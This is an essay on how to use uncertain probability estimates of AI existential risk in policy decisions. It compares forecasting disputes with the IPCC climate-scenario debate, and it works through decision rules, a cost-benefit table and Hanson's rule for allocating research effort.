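A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, and physicists can calculate how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI forecasters have no comparable model of technological progress and government.

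A forecaster's good record on elections does not show skill at predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add a statistical problem. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

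This example makes the problem look harder than it is, because the two forecasters agree on 99% of the events. If both forecast the same events, and every event had a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,100 forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic score. The objection about elections is more serious, because a thousand questions about rare events in the coming year would still be very unlike a question about human extinction.

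Forecasters also disagree widely. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess does not qualify. This is a strong argument against basing a costly law on one published figure, but a weaker one for ignoring the odds, because the government still has to decide something. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the risk. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of that when everything else was so uncertain, and whether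 policies should also work well if the risk is high. The reader has a point, because a government that adopts only measures worth having at zero risk is acting as though the risk were zero.

### What words leave out

The economist Tyler Cowen reached a similar position for different reasons. He argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a technology as radical as AI, that existential risk is "a distant possibility" like every other imagined future, and that society should go ahead with it.

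In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander objects to the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, and that would not be reassuring. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everyone, but this would not make the danger 1%.

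Alexander agrees that the past gives no clear answer. Humanity has survived every major invention since agriculture, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, more intelligent species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times in human evolution, which suggests a risk near 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use the odds, but Alexander concludes that people have to make a best guess, and gives 33%.

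Alexander also asks what "distant possibility" means. It could mean 33%, 5% or 1%, and readers can't tell how far he and Cowen disagree until Cowen picks a figure. Figures can cause confusion too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her own 15% estimate optimistic, although it was about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. But because she gave a number, other people could notice the difference.

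Alexander suggests that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%, but this does not suit a scenario map with four exclusive cases. They cannot each get 50%, and an equal split would bring back partition dependence, so the mapmaker still needs reasons for the odds.

### The climate scenarios of 2000

Climate scientists had much the same dispute a generation ago. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions for the twenty-first century. It treated them as "equally possible" and gave no likelihoods. The scenarios produced warming projections of 1.4 to 5.8°C over the century, compared with a previous upper limit of 3.5°C.

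In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider (2001) argued that people had to assess how likely the warming was before they could combat it. Two months later, in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied that researchers should study all potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one.

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes the arguments for and against assigning probabilities to scenarios. Critics of unweighted scenarios predicted that users would pick among them arbitrarily or assume that all were equally probable. Defenders doubted that anyone could put reliable odds on social and economic trends after 2050. They also pointed out that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was accepted widely enough to pass the panel's review.

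The critics' prediction came true. One team gave 35 of the scenarios equal weight and calculated a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C, while another made its own estimates and got 1.1 to 4.5°C. Schenk and Lensink found that one writer treated a very high-emissions scenario as "business as usual", while some of the scenarios' creators gave a similar status to a different scenario. Schenk and Lensink proposed verbal labels such as "extremely optimistic" as a compromise.

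Leaving out the scenarios' odds also made it impossible to calculate the overall chance of passing a given level of warming. In testimony to the US Senate, Schneider (2003) combined two emissions scenarios with low, middle and high estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. In the scenario with heavy use of fossil fuels, both the middle and high estimates led to more than 3.5°C of warming by 2100. Suppose the chance of passing that threshold is 60% with heavy fossil fuel use and 20% with cleaner technology. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the overall chance is 40%. If heavy fossil fuel use has only a 10% chance, the overall chance falls to 24%.

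The argument resumed in 2020, when Hausfather and Peters, in *Emissions*, urged people to stop presenting the worst-case scenario as the most likely outcome. They also wanted a single set of best-estimate probabilities for all the scenarios. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, agreed that the worst case was not among the most likely, but warned that one set of probabilities could give decision-makers false certainty.

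Current practice is closer to the second view. In April, Van Vuuren (2026) and a large group of colleagues published the seven scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, which are summarised in PBL's *New Global Climate Scenarios*. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* explains that modellers still choose scenarios to span a wide range of plausible outcomes. The highest scenario now has lower emissions than before, though warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, according to WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*. The lowest no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C. Some researchers do attach odds to scenarios, and the EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) explains how.

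After 25 years, climate modellers mostly express their views on likelihood by revising their list of emissions paths. This works partly because physics connects each path to a range of temperatures, so even seven paths support a great deal of calculation. Nothing similar connects each AI future on a list to a range of outcomes. Dropping a future from such a list also amounts to giving it a probability near zero, without stating a figure that others can dispute.

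### Between one number and none

A range is the simplest compromise. Readers who see "5% to 40%" can decide how cautious to be, whereas a forecaster who gives only 15% has already made part of that decision for them.

However, separate ranges for each case can mislead. Suppose one adviser gives direct singularity 60%, slow machines 20% and everything else 20%, while another gives them 20%, 20% and 60%. Direct singularity and "everything else" then each range from 20% to 60%, and a pessimist who took the top of both ranges would have 120% before counting slow machines. It is safer to keep the two complete maps as a set. Using several probability distributions instead of one is called *imprecise probability*.

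An option that does best on every map in the set is the best choice, however much weight each map deserves. If the best option differs between maps, the decision-maker needs another rule. The IPCC describes two kinds. One gives each option a single score, for example by combining its best and worst expected results, and the other leaves some options unranked.

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, recommend starting with the decision rather than the odds under *deep uncertainty*, where people do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the odds to put into it, or the values for judging the results. Analysts usually estimate the odds first and then find the policy with the best average result. In the proposed method, they first run a policy through thousands of simulated futures, identify those in which it does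 badly, and look for cheap ways to protect against them. They consider the odds last, by asking how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be to justify a different policy.

Lempert and colleagues admit that the method still depends on judgement, because someone chooses the models and the policies to test. But people who can't agree on a probability may well agree on whether it is above or below the level at which the decision changes.

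### When the range changes the decision

In an invented example, an existential catastrophe from AI counts as a loss of 100 units, and a government is considering whether to restrict AI development now or prepare to restrict it if warning signs appear. The loss from preparing includes the chance of having to impose the restrictions later. The three probabilities come from the tournament and are the superforecasters' median, the experts' median and the experts' 75th percentile.

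| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Net gain if the risk is 0.38% | If it is 3% | If it is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prepare | 0.3 | 30% | −0.19 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Restrict now | 2 | 50% | −1.81 | −0.5 | 4.0 |

Each net gain is 100 × the risk × the share of that risk removed, minus the cost. For example, at a 12% risk, the net gain from restricting is 100 × 0.12 × 0.5 − 2 = 4.

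Each policy is best somewhere in the published range of probabilities. Doing nothing is best when the probability is below 1%, preparing is best from 1% to 8.5%, and restricting is best above that. A government that can't settle on a probability could choose the policy that never does much worse than the best one. Preparing falls short of the best policy by at most 0.7 units, compared with 1.81 for restricting and 4 for doing nothing. Lawrence and colleagues recommend similar plans for coastal flooding, where defences take a long time to build and may last more than 50 years. Planners take some steps now and agree in advance which signals will trigger the next ones.

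The same range makes no difference to the decision on a cheaper measure. Suppose independent testing of new AI systems costs 0.01 units and removes 5% of the risk. It is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2%, so the superforecaster at 0.38% and the expert at 12% should both support it. The superforecasters whose estimates were near zero would need another reason to support it, such as finding ordinary faults.

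The example also assumes that restrictions reduce the risk. If they increase it, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, restricting now is a mistake at every probability in the table. Estimating a policy's effect can therefore matter more than estimating the risk more accurately.

The size of the loss matters as well. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 100,000 units instead of 100, restricting now would be the best of the three policies even if its probability were only 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God however small the chance that he exists.

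### One percent against a century

In 2015, a writer in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can, compared speeding up progress with changing the probabilities of humanity's long-term scenarios. The writer thought that even a lifetime of work by an ideally suited person would hardly speed up progress by more than 100 years, which would give humanity about 100 extra years of advanced civilisation. A comparable effort might conceivably shift the probabilities by 1%. If the future counts for 14 billion years, roughly the age of the universe, that shift is worth 140 million years. On these figures, changing the probabilities is 1.4 million times as valuable as speeding up progress.

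Most of that advantage comes from the 14 billion years. The two kinds of work are equally valuable if the future counts for 10,000 years, because 1% of 10,000 is 100. The writer's 14-billion-year figure depends on disputed ideas in decision theory and cosmology, which imply that the value of later years declines very slowly. If civilisation had a steady 0.1% chance of ending each year, it could expect to last about 1,000 years. One per cent of that is 10 years, so a century of faster progress would be about ten times as valuable.

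The advantage also depends on the shift lasting. If each century brings a 1% chance that later generations or events erase the difference between the good and bad futures, the difference lasts 10,000 years on average, which is too short to preserve the advantage. The calculation also assumes that a year in the good future is worth one unit more than a year in the bad one. If both futures were fairly good, that difference would be smaller, and the gain would shrink in proportion to it.

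A shift much smaller than 1% would also match the century of progress. With a future of 14 billion years, one part in 140 million would be enough. But the person doing the work has to know which way the odds will move. With a 60% chance of moving them one point in the right direction and a 40% chance of moving them one point in the wrong direction, the expected shift is 0.2 points, and it falls to zero if the chances are equal.

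A scenario map gives very little help in judging the value of one person's work. That value depends on how much the work changes the odds of catastrophe and hardly at all on the starting odds, since a drop from 6% to 5% is worth as much as a drop from 41% to 40%. No published estimate is precise enough to detect a change of one percentage point. In the surveys of AI researchers, rewording the question moved the median by five points.

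### Hanson's rule for attention

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson suggests using the odds more modestly, to divide research effort among future scenarios roughly in proportion to their probability, "with some kicker for extremity of consequences". He would keep that adjustment small at first, because researchers can't know how extreme a scenario is, or how much anyone could influence it, until they have studied it.

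Hanson gives no formula, but the rule can be derived by assuming that each doubling of effort on a scenario adds the same benefit. The expected benefit is the sum of *p*ᵢ ln *x*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of scenario *i* and *x*ᵢ is the number of people studying it. Adding one person to a scenario increases the sum by about *p*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ. Expected benefit is highest when this figure is equal for every scenario, which makes effort proportional to probability. With 100 researchers, a scenario with a 10% chance gets 10 of them. If its consequences count double, it gets about 18, since its weight is 20 out of a total of 110.

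The rule's advice is outdated if the odds are. In 2019 Hanson, who expected human-level AI to take a century or more, complained that AI risk took up far too much of the attention people gave to the future. With the arrival dates forecasters gave in 2026, the same rule justifies much more work on AI and less on emulation.

Mistakes in the odds do limited damage, however. Suppose emulation has a 5% chance of coming first, as recent estimates of when AI will arrive imply, but a research institute still uses the 33% based on the 2011 poll and assigns 33 of its 100 researchers to emulation. Under the formula, this does as much harm as losing about 21 researchers and dividing the rest correctly.
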